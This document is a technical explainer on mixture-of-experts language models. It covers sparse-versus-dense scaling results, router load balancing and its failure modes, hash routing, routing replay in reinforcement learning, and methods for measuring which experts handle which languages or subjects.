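Whether a sparse model beats a dense one depends partly on what the comparison holds constant. Comparing them at equal active parameters and equal training data favours the sparse model most, because its extra stored parameters are not counted. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a dense model and a standard sparse model, each with about 1 billion active parameters, on the same 130 billion tokens. The sparse model scored 37.5 against the dense model's 33.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and 5.2 against 2.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

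With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can also trade model size against the amount of training text. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that sparse models were more efficient only up to a certain size, but they used a fixed amount of data. Ludziejewski and colleagues let the data vary and predict that, for a given amount of compute, more experts always give a lower loss. The best sparse model has fewer active parameters than the best dense one and trains on more text. At 10²² operations, their best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens, while their best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens.

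Tian and colleagues measure the saving as "efficiency leverage", the training compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute a sparse model needs to reach it. Their scaling law predicts a leverage of more than 7 at 10²² operations, for a granularity of 12 and 3.1 per cent of experts active. To test this, they trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense one with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the arithmetic. However, it stores 17.5 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the dense model, and a sevenfold reduction in operations usually reduces chip time by less than that. In their data, leverage grows with the compute budget, but *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* complicates extrapolating that trend.

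That 2026 paper describes cases in which adding experts mainly changes the constants of a scaling law, not its exponents. In those cases, the saving would stay at a fixed factor however large the budget.

Equal memory is the hardest comparison for a sparse model, because a dense model of the same total size uses all its parameters on every token. Ludziejewski and colleagues used their law to predict the best number of experts when the model and its stored keys and values must fit on given hardware. A prediction of one expert means that a dense model is best.

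| Training operations | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Dense models are better when the compute budget is large relative to the available memory. A dense model that fills 80 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter has at most 40 billion parameters, and 10²⁴ operations would train it on about 4 trillion tokens. The same budget would train a sparse model of the same total size on even more text, but the additional text would help little. The table is based on models of up to 5 billion parameters with full-width experts and k = 1, so its larger entries are extrapolations. In a direct comparison at small scale, Ludziejewski and colleagues confirmed that models with two and four experts can reach a lower loss than a dense model with the same compute and the same 1.1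 billion total parameters.

Li and colleagues compared sparse and dense models under a stricter condition, keeping total parameters, compute and data all equal. They trained nearly 200 models of about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 of about 7 billion. With total size and compute fixed, models at both sizes did best with about 20 per cent of their parameters active. The best 2-billion-parameter sparse model beat the dense one by a small margin, 0.0064 bits per character on held-out text, and came within 0.0049 of a dense model with 1.8 times the compute.

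To use the same compute, however, that sparse model had to read 4.6 times as much text. Li and colleagues equalised the data by having the sparse models read the dense model's text several times. Among their larger models, the sparse ones still had lower error on held-out text, but they did less well on benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter sparse model trained on fresh text beat a dense model on 12 of 16 tests. The version trained on repeated text beat the dense model on only 4, and its MMLU score fell to 24.6, about what guessing would give. The dense model had 1.9 times the compute, so these results do not show which would do better with equal resources. Li and colleagues report that, after fine-tuning, the model trained on repeated text did better than both of the others.

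Li and colleagues' best active share of 20 per cent is consistent with the extreme sparsity favoured in Tian and colleagues' experiments, because the two studies treated total size differently. Tian and colleagues let it grow as the model became sparser, whereas Li and colleagues fixed it, so a lower active share left less computation for each token. Studies disagree about whether 20 per cent holds for larger models. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a study by the Chinese company Tencent and the University of Macau based on 446 experiments, finds that the best active share falls as total size grows. Li and colleagues attribute a similar earlier finding to models that had not trained for long enough, but their evidence covers models only up to 7 billion parameters.

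### Recall and reasoning

A lower loss does not guarantee equal gains on every kind of task. In *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), Jelassi and colleagues argued that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning, according to the summary in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025). This is plausible because an expert can hold facts that few tokens need, so storage grows with the number of experts. Reasoning depends more on how much computation each token gets.

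The matched pair of models in *EMO* cannot settle whether sparsity helps knowledge more than reasoning. The sparse model gained 4.5 points on MMLU, which depends heavily on knowledge, and 2.5 on GSM8K, which depends heavily on reasoning. But the relative gain was larger on GSM8K, where the score nearly doubled. Both GSM8K scores are also so low that we can infer little from them about models that can do the problems.

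The experiments of Li and colleagues fit a weaker form of the claim, in which extra experts seem to favour recall but do not rule out better reasoning. Among models trained on fresh text, those with an active share below 20 per cent did better on knowledge than those above it. After fine-tuning, these very sparse models overtook a dense model on knowledge but remained clearly behind in mathematics. Before fine-tuning, models with a share above 20 per cent beat the dense model on knowledge and lost to it on reasoning. At 20 per cent, however, the sparse models beat the dense model in every category with about half the compute.

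In these experiments, repeating the training data did little harm to reasoning but considerably lowered scores on knowledge tests. A developer who adds experts without adding new text may therefore lose much of the expected benefit.

*Optimal Sparsity* reports that reasoning performance does not steadily rise or fall as models become sparser. The sparsity with the lowest training loss may therefore be the wrong choice for a model meant for mathematics or code, and a developer would need to test candidate designs on those tasks before fixing E and k.

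## Training the router and balancing the load

The router has to learn which experts suit a token while the experts are still learning. Training uses the prediction error to correct only the experts that run, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose expert 1 happens to score slightly higher than the others at the start. It runs on more tokens, gets more corrections and becomes more useful than the others. Training then raises its router scores, because giving it more weight lowers the error, so it runs on still more tokens in the next batch. This loop ends in routing collapse, in which a few experts process most tokens. Engineers call the neglected ones dead experts, because they take up memory but contribute almost nothing.

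Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues measured how much an unbalanced router can waste in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021). In a small model, they replaced one feed-forward network with 64 experts and ran one expert per token. This raised the parameter count from 222 million to 751 million but kept the arithmetic per token about the same. They then varied the strength of a penalty on uneven loads.

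| Model | Strength of penalty | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | | 24.90 |
| 64 experts | 0 | 24.80 |
| 64 experts | 0.01 | 23.95 |
| 64 experts | 0.1 | 23.65 |
| 64 experts | 0.5 | 23.68 |

Without the penalty, 529 million extra parameters lowered perplexity by only 0.10. With a well-chosen one they lowered it by 1.25.

Developers balance loads to prevent dead experts and to keep all the chips equally busy. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has confused these two goals. Preventing dead experts only requires that every expert get enough tokens over the course of training. Keeping the chips equally busy requires nearly equal loads at every moment, which is much stricter and can stop experts from specialising.

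### The balancing loss

The usual remedy adds a second term to the training objective. For one layer and one batch of tokens, it is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = E\sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i$$

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the probability the router gives to expert i, averaged over all the tokens. With four experts and one selection per token, an uneven router might produce these values:

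| Expert | Share f | Mean probability P | f × P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.385 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

The products sum to 0.43, and multiplying by 4 gives 1.72. If every share and every mean probability were 0.25, the result would be 4 × 4 × 0.0625 = 1.

The formula needs both quantities because fᵢ comes from a count, which changes in jumps and so can't be used to work out which way to adjust the router. Pᵢ can, because it changes smoothly with the router's parameters. The slope of the loss with respect to Pᵢ is Efᵢ, which is 2.8 for expert 1 and 0.4 for each of the others. Training therefore pushes down on expert 1's probability seven times as hard as on any other expert's, and the probability it loses goes to the others.

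Training minimises the prediction loss plus a small multiple of the balancing loss. With a multiplier of 0.008, the penalty for the uneven router above would be 0.008 × 0.72, or about 0.006, higher than for a balanced one. A larger multiplier gives more even loads but lets the balancing term override more of what the router learns from prediction.

Loads can be uneven even when the balancing loss is near 1. If the router gave every token probabilities of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, it would send all of them to expert 1, yet the loss would be only 4 × 0.28 = 1.12. Developers should therefore monitor the token counts too. Some implementations count each of a token's k selections in full, which makes the balanced value k instead of 1.

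### Penalising large scores

Only the gaps between router scores affect the softmax, so nothing in the formulas so far stops all the scores from growing together. In 2022, Zoph and colleagues added a penalty, the router z-loss, which averages the following quantity over tokens:

$$\left(\ln\sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{z_j}\right)^2$$

The exponentials of the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 from the first section sum to 11.48. The logarithm of that sum is 2.44, which is squared to give a penalty of about 6. Adding 100 to each score raises the penalty to about 10,500.

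Large scores cause trouble because computers round them more coarsely than small ones. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 2 are about 0.016 apart, but those near 100 are 0.5 apart. Rounding could change which expert the router selects.

Large values elsewhere in the layer can also destabilise training. While training its V4 models, DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in the loss to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which routing seemed to make worse. Restarting from an earlier point helped only until the next jump. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, two measures stopped the jumps. The developers limited the values inside each expert, keeping each entry of W_up h between −10 and 10 and capping the gate at 10.

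DeepSeek also introduced "anticipatory routing", in which the model processes a batch with its current parameters but selects experts using parameters from some steps earlier. This takes about 20 per cent more time, so the system uses it only for a while after a jump. DeepSeek does not claim to know why either measure works.

### Capacity limits and expert choice

A stricter approach caps the number of tokens an expert may process at the balanced load multiplied by a capacity factor. For 1,000 tokens, four experts and one selection per token, the balanced load is 250, and a factor of 1.25 gives a cap of 312. An expert with a share of 0.7 would receive 700 tokens and drop 388. A dropped token gets no routed expert's output in that layer, and its hidden state continues along the residual stream.

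The cap makes computing time and memory predictable, but it discards tokens because of when they arrived or how crowded the expert was, regardless of how useful the expert would have been for them. Newer training software can process uneven loads without dropping any tokens, and Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in the experiments from *Demons in the Detail* described below.

Expert-choice routing, which Yanqi Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2022, reverses the selection, so that each expert takes its highest-scoring tokens until it is full. This guarantees equal loads. In the example, each of the four experts would take 250 tokens. Some tokens might go to several experts and others to none.

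Letting experts choose their tokens works poorly for a model that generates text one token at a time. Whether an expert takes a token depends on the scores of the other tokens in the sequence, including later ones that don't yet exist during generation. Qiu and colleagues note that a later workaround, which adds extra routers, had been demonstrated only for two experts.

### A bias for each expert

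DeepSeek-V3 popularised a method that leaves the prediction loss almost alone. Each expert has a bias, bᵢ, which the router adds to its score sᵢ only when selecting:

$$T = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the highest } s_i + b_i$$

The weights on the selected experts' outputs still come from sᵢ. After every training step, the software lowers each overloaded expert's bias by a fixed amount and raises each underloaded expert's bias by the same amount. These updates use no gradient, so they do not pull the router's parameters away from what helps prediction.

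DeepSeek-V4 changes an expert's bias by 0.001 per update. If an overloaded expert outscores an underloaded one by 0.1 on some token, lowering the first expert's bias and raising the second's closes the gap in 50 updates. DeepSeek also keeps a balancing loss within each sequence, with a multiplier of only 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance.

Changing the step size gives little control over how strictly the load is balanced. Falke and colleagues found that the degree of balance stayed the same over a range of step sizes, and that the method abruptly stopped working outside it.

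### The batch over which to balance

Every load-balancing method has to define the set of tokens over which loads should be even. Large training runs divide each global batch, the text used for one parameter update, into micro-batches that fit on a chip. A micro-batch may contain only one or a few sequences, often from a single source. Common training software formerly calculated the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch and then averaged the results.

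Suppose one sequence is computer code and another is a legal judgment. The router sends the code evenly to experts 1 and 2 and the judgment evenly to experts 3 and 4, giving each chosen expert a probability of 0.5. Over both sequences, each expert has a share of 0.25 and the loss is 1. Within the code alone, the shares are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the loss is 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2, and the loss for the judgment is also 2. Balancing within each sequence therefore penalises this division of labour, with a loss twice the minimum, although every expert has the same amount of work overall.

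Qiu and colleagues tested the effect by sharing the token counts between chips before calculating the loss. This adds little communication, because each chip sends only one number per expert in each layer. If there are too few chips to process the global batch at once, the software can accumulate the counts over successive micro-batches.

| Total / active parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced over | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
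|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 / 0.6 billion | 120 billion | 4 | 41.6 | 13.6 | 8.167 |
| | | 512 | 43.5 | 15.3 | 8.038 |
| 15 / 2.5 billion | 400 billion | 16 | 60.0 | 48.1 | 5.778 |
| | | 512 | 60.8 | 54.3 | 5.603 |
| 43 / 6.6 billion | 120 billion | 8 | 55.0 | 42.1 | 5.862 |
| | | 128 | 57.3 | 46.3 | 5.779 |

Perplexity is the steadier evidence here. In a longer run of the smallest model, perplexity improved slightly when the number of sequences rose from 128 to 512, while the GSM8K score fell from 28.8 to 25.4. Raising the number of sequences from 2 to 8 lowered perplexity more than using six experts per token instead of four did.

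A larger batch contains more tokens as well as more varied ones. To separate these effects, Qiu and colleagues calculated the balancing loss from a random sample of the global batch the size of a micro-batch. For the smallest model, this gave a perplexity of 8.041, almost as low as with the full global batch, so the variety of the text explains nearly all of the improvement. The best perplexity from weakening the micro-batch penalty instead was 8.154.

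The experts also became more specialised with global balancing. With micro-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics, and most experts were selected about equally often on literature. With global balancing, many exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Tokens from several kinds of Chinese text went to similar experts, which hardly overlapped with those used for code. These frequencies show where tokens went, which is weaker evidence of specialisation than a test of what the experts do with them.

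Balancing over more sequences works best from the start of training. After 100,000 training steps, a model balanced over 512 sequences throughout reached a perplexity of 7.199, and one balanced over 2 reached 7.383. Switching from 2 to 512 after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, recovering just over half of the difference. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to routing choices settling early.

Global balancing slowed the 43-billion-parameter model by 5.8 per cent, because individual chips can have uneven loads at any given moment. Adding a micro-batch penalty at a hundredth of the strength reduced the slowdown to 2.6 per cent and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

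### Routing with a known answer

For ordinary text, nobody knows the ideal routing, so it is hard to tell how far a trained router falls short. Falke and colleagues, at Amazon, built a test case with a plausible ideal routing. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Each model had one layer of 32 experts and ran four per token, so four experts could serve each language.

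Their reference router sends a token to its language's four experts if a simple classifier can confidently identify the language from that token alone. Other tokens, such as digits and punctuation, can go to any expert. With about half of the tokens assigned by language, this router gave a lower loss than any learned router they tried. Assigning every token by language gave the highest loss of all, which suggests that a strict division handles much of the text badly, even when the text has obvious divisions.

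They scored the learned routers on two measures. Routing purity is the largest share of an expert's language-specific tokens that comes from one language, averaged over the experts. An expert whose language-specific tokens were 60 per cent Thai would score 0.6. Expert utilisation is the sum of the experts' shares of the tokens, with each share capped at 1/E, where E is the number of experts. The uneven router with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would score 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.55, and a balanced router would score 1.

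Falke and colleagues compared 98 configurations, using the balancing loss, the expert bias, and two methods that assign tokens to experts in equal or nearly equal numbers. When they balanced over a single sequence, they could raise purity only by lowering utilisation. Balancing over more sequences allowed both to be high, and the choice of method then made little difference. These results agree with those of Qiu and colleagues, whose smallest model, trained with the bias method, reached a perplexity of 8.521 when balanced over 4 sequences and 8.080 over 512. Early claims that the bias method was better than a balancing loss came from comparisons that balanced the two over different batches.

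Capacity limits removed the benefit. Under a strict limit, strong balancing over few sequences worked best because only it avoided dropping many tokens.

The test is easier than real routing in one respect, because the languages mostly use different scripts and a router can reach high purity by recognising characters, without grouping text by subject. But the effect of batch scope also appeared in ordinary training text. Falke and colleagues trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, balancing the load over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilisation was about 0.96 in each case, but the loss fell as the number of sequences rose, with the largest gains on specialised text such as mathematics.

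In the language test, a combined score for purity and utilisation had a rank correlation of −0.80 with the loss, so configurations with better routing tended to predict better. When Falke and colleagues trained the same 98 small configurations on a standard mix of training text, the correlation was only −0.28. Small experiments on ordinary text can therefore easily miss the link between routing and prediction.

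### Routing by a fixed rule

Roller and colleagues replaced the learned router with an arbitrary rule that permanently assigns each token in the vocabulary to one of 64 experts. The rule has no parameters and needs no balancing loss. If a model needs a meaningful division of labour, this change should remove most of the benefit of having experts.

| Rule for choosing one of 64 experts | Perplexity |
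|---|---|
| No experts (dense model) | 24.90 |
| Learned router with balancing loss | 23.65 |
| Random assignment of each vocabulary token | 23.22 |
| Random assignment with evened-out loads | 23.16 |
| Similar tokens in the same expert | 23.90 |
| Similar tokens spread across experts | 23.17 |
| Previous token instead of the current one | 24.16 |
| Position in the text | 25.07 |

The random assignment beat the learned router. Grouping similar tokens did worse, perhaps because an expert that handles many near-synonyms has to make all the fine distinctions between them. Routing by position gave no benefit, so the routing rule has to depend on the content of the text.

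The learned router sometimes did better than the fixed rule. With 16 experts in each of five layers, it reached 23.00 against 23.21, and it also did better on a dataset with a much larger vocabulary. Roller and colleagues still concluded that learned routers of the time were not routing particularly well. Their learned router predates balancing over a global batch, so the comparison is weaker evidence about a well-trained router today.

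Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, repeated the comparison with 1,024 tiny experts per layer in models of about 80 million parameters. A standard linear router reached a perplexity of 32.76, and the best of several simpler learned routers reached 33.93. Perplexity was 35.03 with a router whose random parameters were frozen, and 36.04 when tokens were routed by a hash of their position. They call the losses from fixed routing modest.

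However, their dense model with the same arithmetic per token reached 34.49, better than either fixed rule, so the extra parameters brought no gain under fixed routing in this setting. The experiment does not contradict the success of hashing by token, because they ran each fixed rule only once and Roller and colleagues' evidence suggests that the position hash would fail.

Fixed routing has since been used in a large production model, DeepSeek-V4. Its three hash-routed expert layers are at the start of the network, where DeepSeek-V3 used ordinary dense networks. A fixed rule suits early layers because hidden states there have absorbed little context. DeepSeek changed much else at the same time, so we can't judge hashing by the quality of the model.

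These results suggest that extra capacity can help without any specialisation that a person would find meaningful. In Roller and colleagues' model, a randomly assigned expert handled about 125 unrelated vocabulary entries out of 8,008. It could still learn something useful about those tokens because it always received the same ones. Dividing tokens consistently by content seems to be enough for a large part of the gain.

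Dividing text among the experts more meaningfully may improve prediction further. Qiu and colleagues found better prediction alongside more specialised experts, though relaxing the balancing constraint might have caused both. Falke and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they used a reference router to impose a division by language and the loss fell. However, they tested a one-layer model on text that was unusually easy to separate. Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a model's experts correspond to subjects.

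### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, narrower set of text. Small tests by Roller and colleagues suggest that how the router is handled matters little at this stage, although a balancing loss, which spreads such text evenly over the experts, could undo useful specialisation. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on dialogue, perplexity was 13.67 with or without the balancing loss and 13.61 with the router frozen. Training only the expert layer was worse, at 14.37.

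Reinforcement learning is more sensitive. The model writes answers, a scoring system rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with one program, built for speed, and update the model with another. The update compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it, so the two programs need to compute the same probabilities from the same parameters.

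Two systems running the same model rarely produce exactly the same numbers, because rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds them. In a dense model, a tiny difference usually stays small. In a sparse model that sends each token to its two highest-scoring experts, a tiny difference can change which experts are chosen. If the second and third experts score 1.000 and 0.999, for example, rounding can swap their ranks and send the token to a different expert.

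*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the final scores that two such programs gave to possible next tokens. The typical discrepancy was 0.079 in a dense model. In a sparse model, it was 0.343 for tokens where the programs selected different experts in at least one of 24 layers, and 0.240 where they selected the same experts in every layer. Different selections for the current token therefore explain only part of the sparse model's larger discrepancy. One possible reason for the rest is that different selections for earlier tokens affect later ones through attention.

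Even with perfect arithmetic, an updated router may select different experts for the same text, because the model keeps changing after it has written an answer. *PR2* (2026) calls this router drift.

Most fixes record the experts selected earlier and reuse them. Routing Replay (R2), a 2025 method, records the training program's selections before an update and keeps them fixed during it. This deals with drift but not with the generation program's different choices. Ma and colleagues proposed Rollout Routing Replay (R3) in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025). R3 records the selections made during generation and reuses them in training. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that this addresses both problems.

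R3 reuses the experts selected during generation but recalculates their weights. Suppose the generation program ran experts 1 and 3, and the training program now scores the four experts 2, 1, 0 and −1. Without replay, the training program would run experts 1 and 2 with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. With replay, it runs experts 1 and 3 with weights of 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 0.12. The router can still learn from the result, but *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that the hidden states and weights may differ from those during generation.

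Results with R3 are mixed. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that runs one expert per token, calls R3 the most important change specific to sparse models for keeping reinforcement learning stable. *Relax* (2026) reports that in a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, R3 cut the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38 per cent, but rewards rose in the same way with and without it. Whether a run needs R3 probably depends on how close it is to instability. *Miles v0.1* (2026) says R3 may help less when generation and training run at the same time, because many other differences then contribute to the mismatch.

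R3 also produces a lot of data. For a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which selects 6 experts per token in each of 61 layers, storing each expert number in two bytes would take 732 bytes per token, or about 22 megabytes for a 30,000-token answer.

Another drawback of replaying old selections is that experts the updated router would now select get no corrections. Three methods from 2026 try to avoid this problem or do without replay. PR2 predicts the updated selections and replays those. RSPO weights tokens in the update according to how much their router scores have changed. *Router Drift Control* (2026) keeps the training program's own routing and chooses which answers to train on according to the amount of drift in each.

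DeepSeek instead tries to remove the rounding differences. For V4, it wrote software intended to produce bit-for-bit identical results in training and generation, regardless of a token's position in the batch. This prevents differences between programs running the same parameters, but updating the router can still change which experts it selects.

### Signs of failure

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
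| Routing collapse | A few experts have token shares far above 1/E and others stay near zero. Perplexity is close to that of a dense model with the same active parameters. |
| Balancing over too few sequences | Each expert has nearly the same share of code, mathematics and literature. The selected experts' probabilities are low and differ little between subjects. |
| Capacity cap too low | The count of dropped tokens stays high, and the loss improves when balancing within micro-batches is stronger. |
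| Unsuitable bias step | Loads do not even out, and small changes to the step have either no effect or a sudden one. |
| Runaway values | The loss jumps repeatedly, even after a restart from an earlier point, and expert layers contain extreme values. |
| Mismatch between programs | With identical parameters and text, the two programs select different experts and give different token probabilities. |
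| Router drift | With identical software and text, the parameters before and after an update select different experts. |

Developers need to check the token shares in each layer separately, because an average over the layers could hide a problem near the start of the model. Falke and colleagues found that, in an eight-layer model, utilisation in the first expert layer varied widely between configurations, while in the last it was high in all of them.

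## Measuring which inputs reach which experts

Claims that an expert specialises in law or Hebrew are usually based on counting the tokens the router sends to it. Anyone can do this for a model with open weights, because the router computes its scores anyway. Interpreting the count is harder, since an expert may receive many legal tokens only because it receives many tokens of every kind, and two subjects can share experts by chance.

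### Recording the router's choices

The texts being compared should differ as little as possible except in the property under study. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) compared how two models route Hebrew and English. They used 1,300 passages available in both languages, taken from TED talk transcripts and a translation benchmark, so that differences in topic would not be mistaken for differences in language. They also ran the two languages through the models separately, because attention would otherwise have mixed information from one into the hidden states of the other.

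To record the routing, the researchers attached a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever the model reaches a given component, to every router. The hook takes the hidden state entering the router, computes the scores and the softmax, and returns the selected experts and the probabilities of all experts. The researchers left out padding and formatting tokens because they look the same in both languages. This left 100,000 to 160,000 tokens per language. In a model with 48 expert layers, 100,000 tokens give 4.8 million routing decisions.

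The next step is to aggregate these decisions, one layer at a time. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, use the selection frequency. For expert i and a set of texts A, it is

$$r_i(A) = \frac{\text{tokens in } A \text{ for which the router selects expert } i}{\text{all tokens in } A}$$

The frequencies in a layer add up to k, because the router selects k experts for each token. If it used all experts equally, each would have a frequency of k/E. This is 0.25 in Mixtral and 0.0625 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that runs 8 of 128 experts per layer. A frequency of 0.2 is therefore below average in Mixtral but more than three times the average in the Qwen model.

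Some researchers average the router's probabilities instead. The average also counts experts that score well but narrowly miss selection, so the two measures can rank experts differently.

### Comparing two kinds of text

Jaccard overlap compares the experts that two kinds of text use most. If A and B are the sets of the k most used experts for each kind of text, the overlap is

$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

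which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Jensen-Shannon divergence uses all the frequencies. Dividing them by k gives shares that sum to one, P for one kind of text and Q for the other. If M is the average of P and Q, the divergence is

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

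It is 0 when the two kinds of text are routed identically and 1 when they share no experts. Chen and colleagues subtract it from 1 to measure similarity.

The two measures can give opposite impressions. The table shows invented selection frequencies for two layers, each with four experts and k = 2.

| Layer | Text | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Overlap | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
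| A | Code | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.007 |
| | Law | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | | |
| B | Code | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.096 |
| | Law | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | | |

Overlap between two domains' top-k experts exaggerates small differences near the cutoff and ignores differences within the top k. In layer A, code and law share neither of their top two experts, although the router sends them to experts in almost the same proportions. In layer B, they share both, but every code token goes to expert 1 and every legal token to expert 2.

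Neither number means much without a baseline. Suppose that law text is routed most often to experts 1 and 2, and chemistry text to experts 2 and 5, so the overlap is 1/3. In a layer with eight experts, 13 of the 28 possible pairs include expert 1 or 2, so a randomly chosen pair would share at least one expert with law's pair 46 per cent of the time. In a layer with 64 experts, only 125 of the 2,016 possible pairs do, or 6 per cent. An overlap of 1/3 is therefore unremarkable with eight experts but fairly surprising with 64.

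Picking experts at random is a lenient test because the router selects some experts often, whatever the text. An expert selected for 60 per cent of tokens on any subject will be in every subject's top k. To test whether subject matters, a researcher can shuffle the subject labels among the documents and measure again. Shuffling preserves how often each expert is selected overall but removes any link with the subject. Bar Joseph and colleagues describe a similar control, which splits one language's texts at random and treats the halves as two languages, so that any divergence between them is sampling noise.

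### Early results from open models

The first analyses of large open models disagreed. Jiang and colleagues compared Mixtral's routing across parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, and found no obvious patterns by topic. Scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy documents were distributed across the experts in very similar ways. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems differed, and the difference was slight.

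"OLMoE: Open Mixture-of-Experts Language Models" (2024) reported stronger patterns than those found in Mixtral. Some of OLMoE's experts received certain kinds of text, such as code or scientific papers, far more often than they would under an even split. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and Mixtral has 8, but the models also differ in training data and method, so the comparison does not show why OLMoE's patterns are stronger.

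In DeepSeek's report on V3, routing differed more between parts of the Pile in a model balanced with expert biases than in one trained with a balancing loss. The two methods also balanced load over different sets of tokens, which may explain the difference.

### Boosting a mathematics expert

Those studies only observed routing. Do, Le and Tran also changed it in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026). They studied ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters and concluded that domain-specific experts do exist.

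They first estimated how strongly the model's prediction error responds to each token in a question. The most influential tokens, between 15 and 50 per cent of the total, counted as domain-specific and the rest as common. Each expert then received a score:

$$g = \text{selection frequency} \times (\text{domain-specific share} - \text{common share})$$

If the router selects an expert for 20 per cent of the tokens in mathematics questions, and 60 per cent of those tokens are domain-specific, the score is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04.

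This score compares tokens within mathematics questions, not across subjects, so an expert that receives the influential words in every subject would score well in all of them. The score can also rank a rarely used expert above one that receives far more domain-specific tokens. An expert with a frequency of 0.5 and a domain-specific share of 45 per cent scores −0.05, while one with a frequency of 0.01 that receives only common tokens scores −0.01. This matters only if few experts have positive scores.

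Do and colleagues then multiplied the router's weight for the highest-scoring expert by 3. They tested the ten models on a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. All ten models improved, by 3 to 45 per cent. In further tests on four models, they boosted about 1 per cent of the experts and raised average accuracy across mathematics and three sciences by 1.5 to 14.5 points.

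However, they report no test that boosts a randomly chosen expert, or a mathematics expert on law questions, so the gains may come from something other than subject knowledge. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 50.2 on chemistry unaided and 79.2 with its chemistry experts boosted. But it scored 78.0 with an earlier method that boosts experts associated with "thinking" in general, and 79.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. The similar results from three such different methods suggest that something unrelated to chemistry experts was holding the model back.

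The detailed tests on biology are also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, scored 76.4 without boosting. Boosting 20 or 30 experts raised this to 78.7 and 77.4, but boosting 5, 10 or 50 lowered it to between 73.3 and 74.1. In a separate test of boost size with 20 experts, multiplying their weights by 10 gave 77.0, and so did multiplying them by 0.1, which should suppress the supposed specialists. MMLU-Pro has about 860 questions per subject on average, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The 78.7 from the best setting is also the figure in the main results, so the researchers appear to have chosen the setting using the same questions they used to measure the gain.

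The gains carried over to a different test, GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. Experts identified with MMLU-Pro raised the four models' average scores on it by 4.8 to 27.1 points. This makes overfitting to one test a less likely explanation, but it does not show that the experts are specific to a subject.

### Experts and languages

Languages are an easier place to look for specialisation than subjects, because they often differ in script and nearly always in vocabulary. Bar Joseph and colleagues measured an expert's preference by comparing its average router probability for Hebrew, a_he, with that for English, a_en:

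$$\text{LSI} = \frac{a_{\text{he}} - a_{\text{en}}}{a_{\text{he}} + a_{\text{en}}}$$

This language specificity index is 1 for an expert that receives weight only from Hebrew and −1 for one that receives it only from English. An expert counts as Hebrew-specialised above 0.1 and English-specialised below −0.1. The threshold is low, since an expert with probabilities of 0.011 for Hebrew and 0.009 for English reaches it with only 22 per cent more weight from Hebrew.

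| Model | Hebrew | English | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B base | 18 (14.1%) | 16 (12.5%) | 94 (73.4%) |
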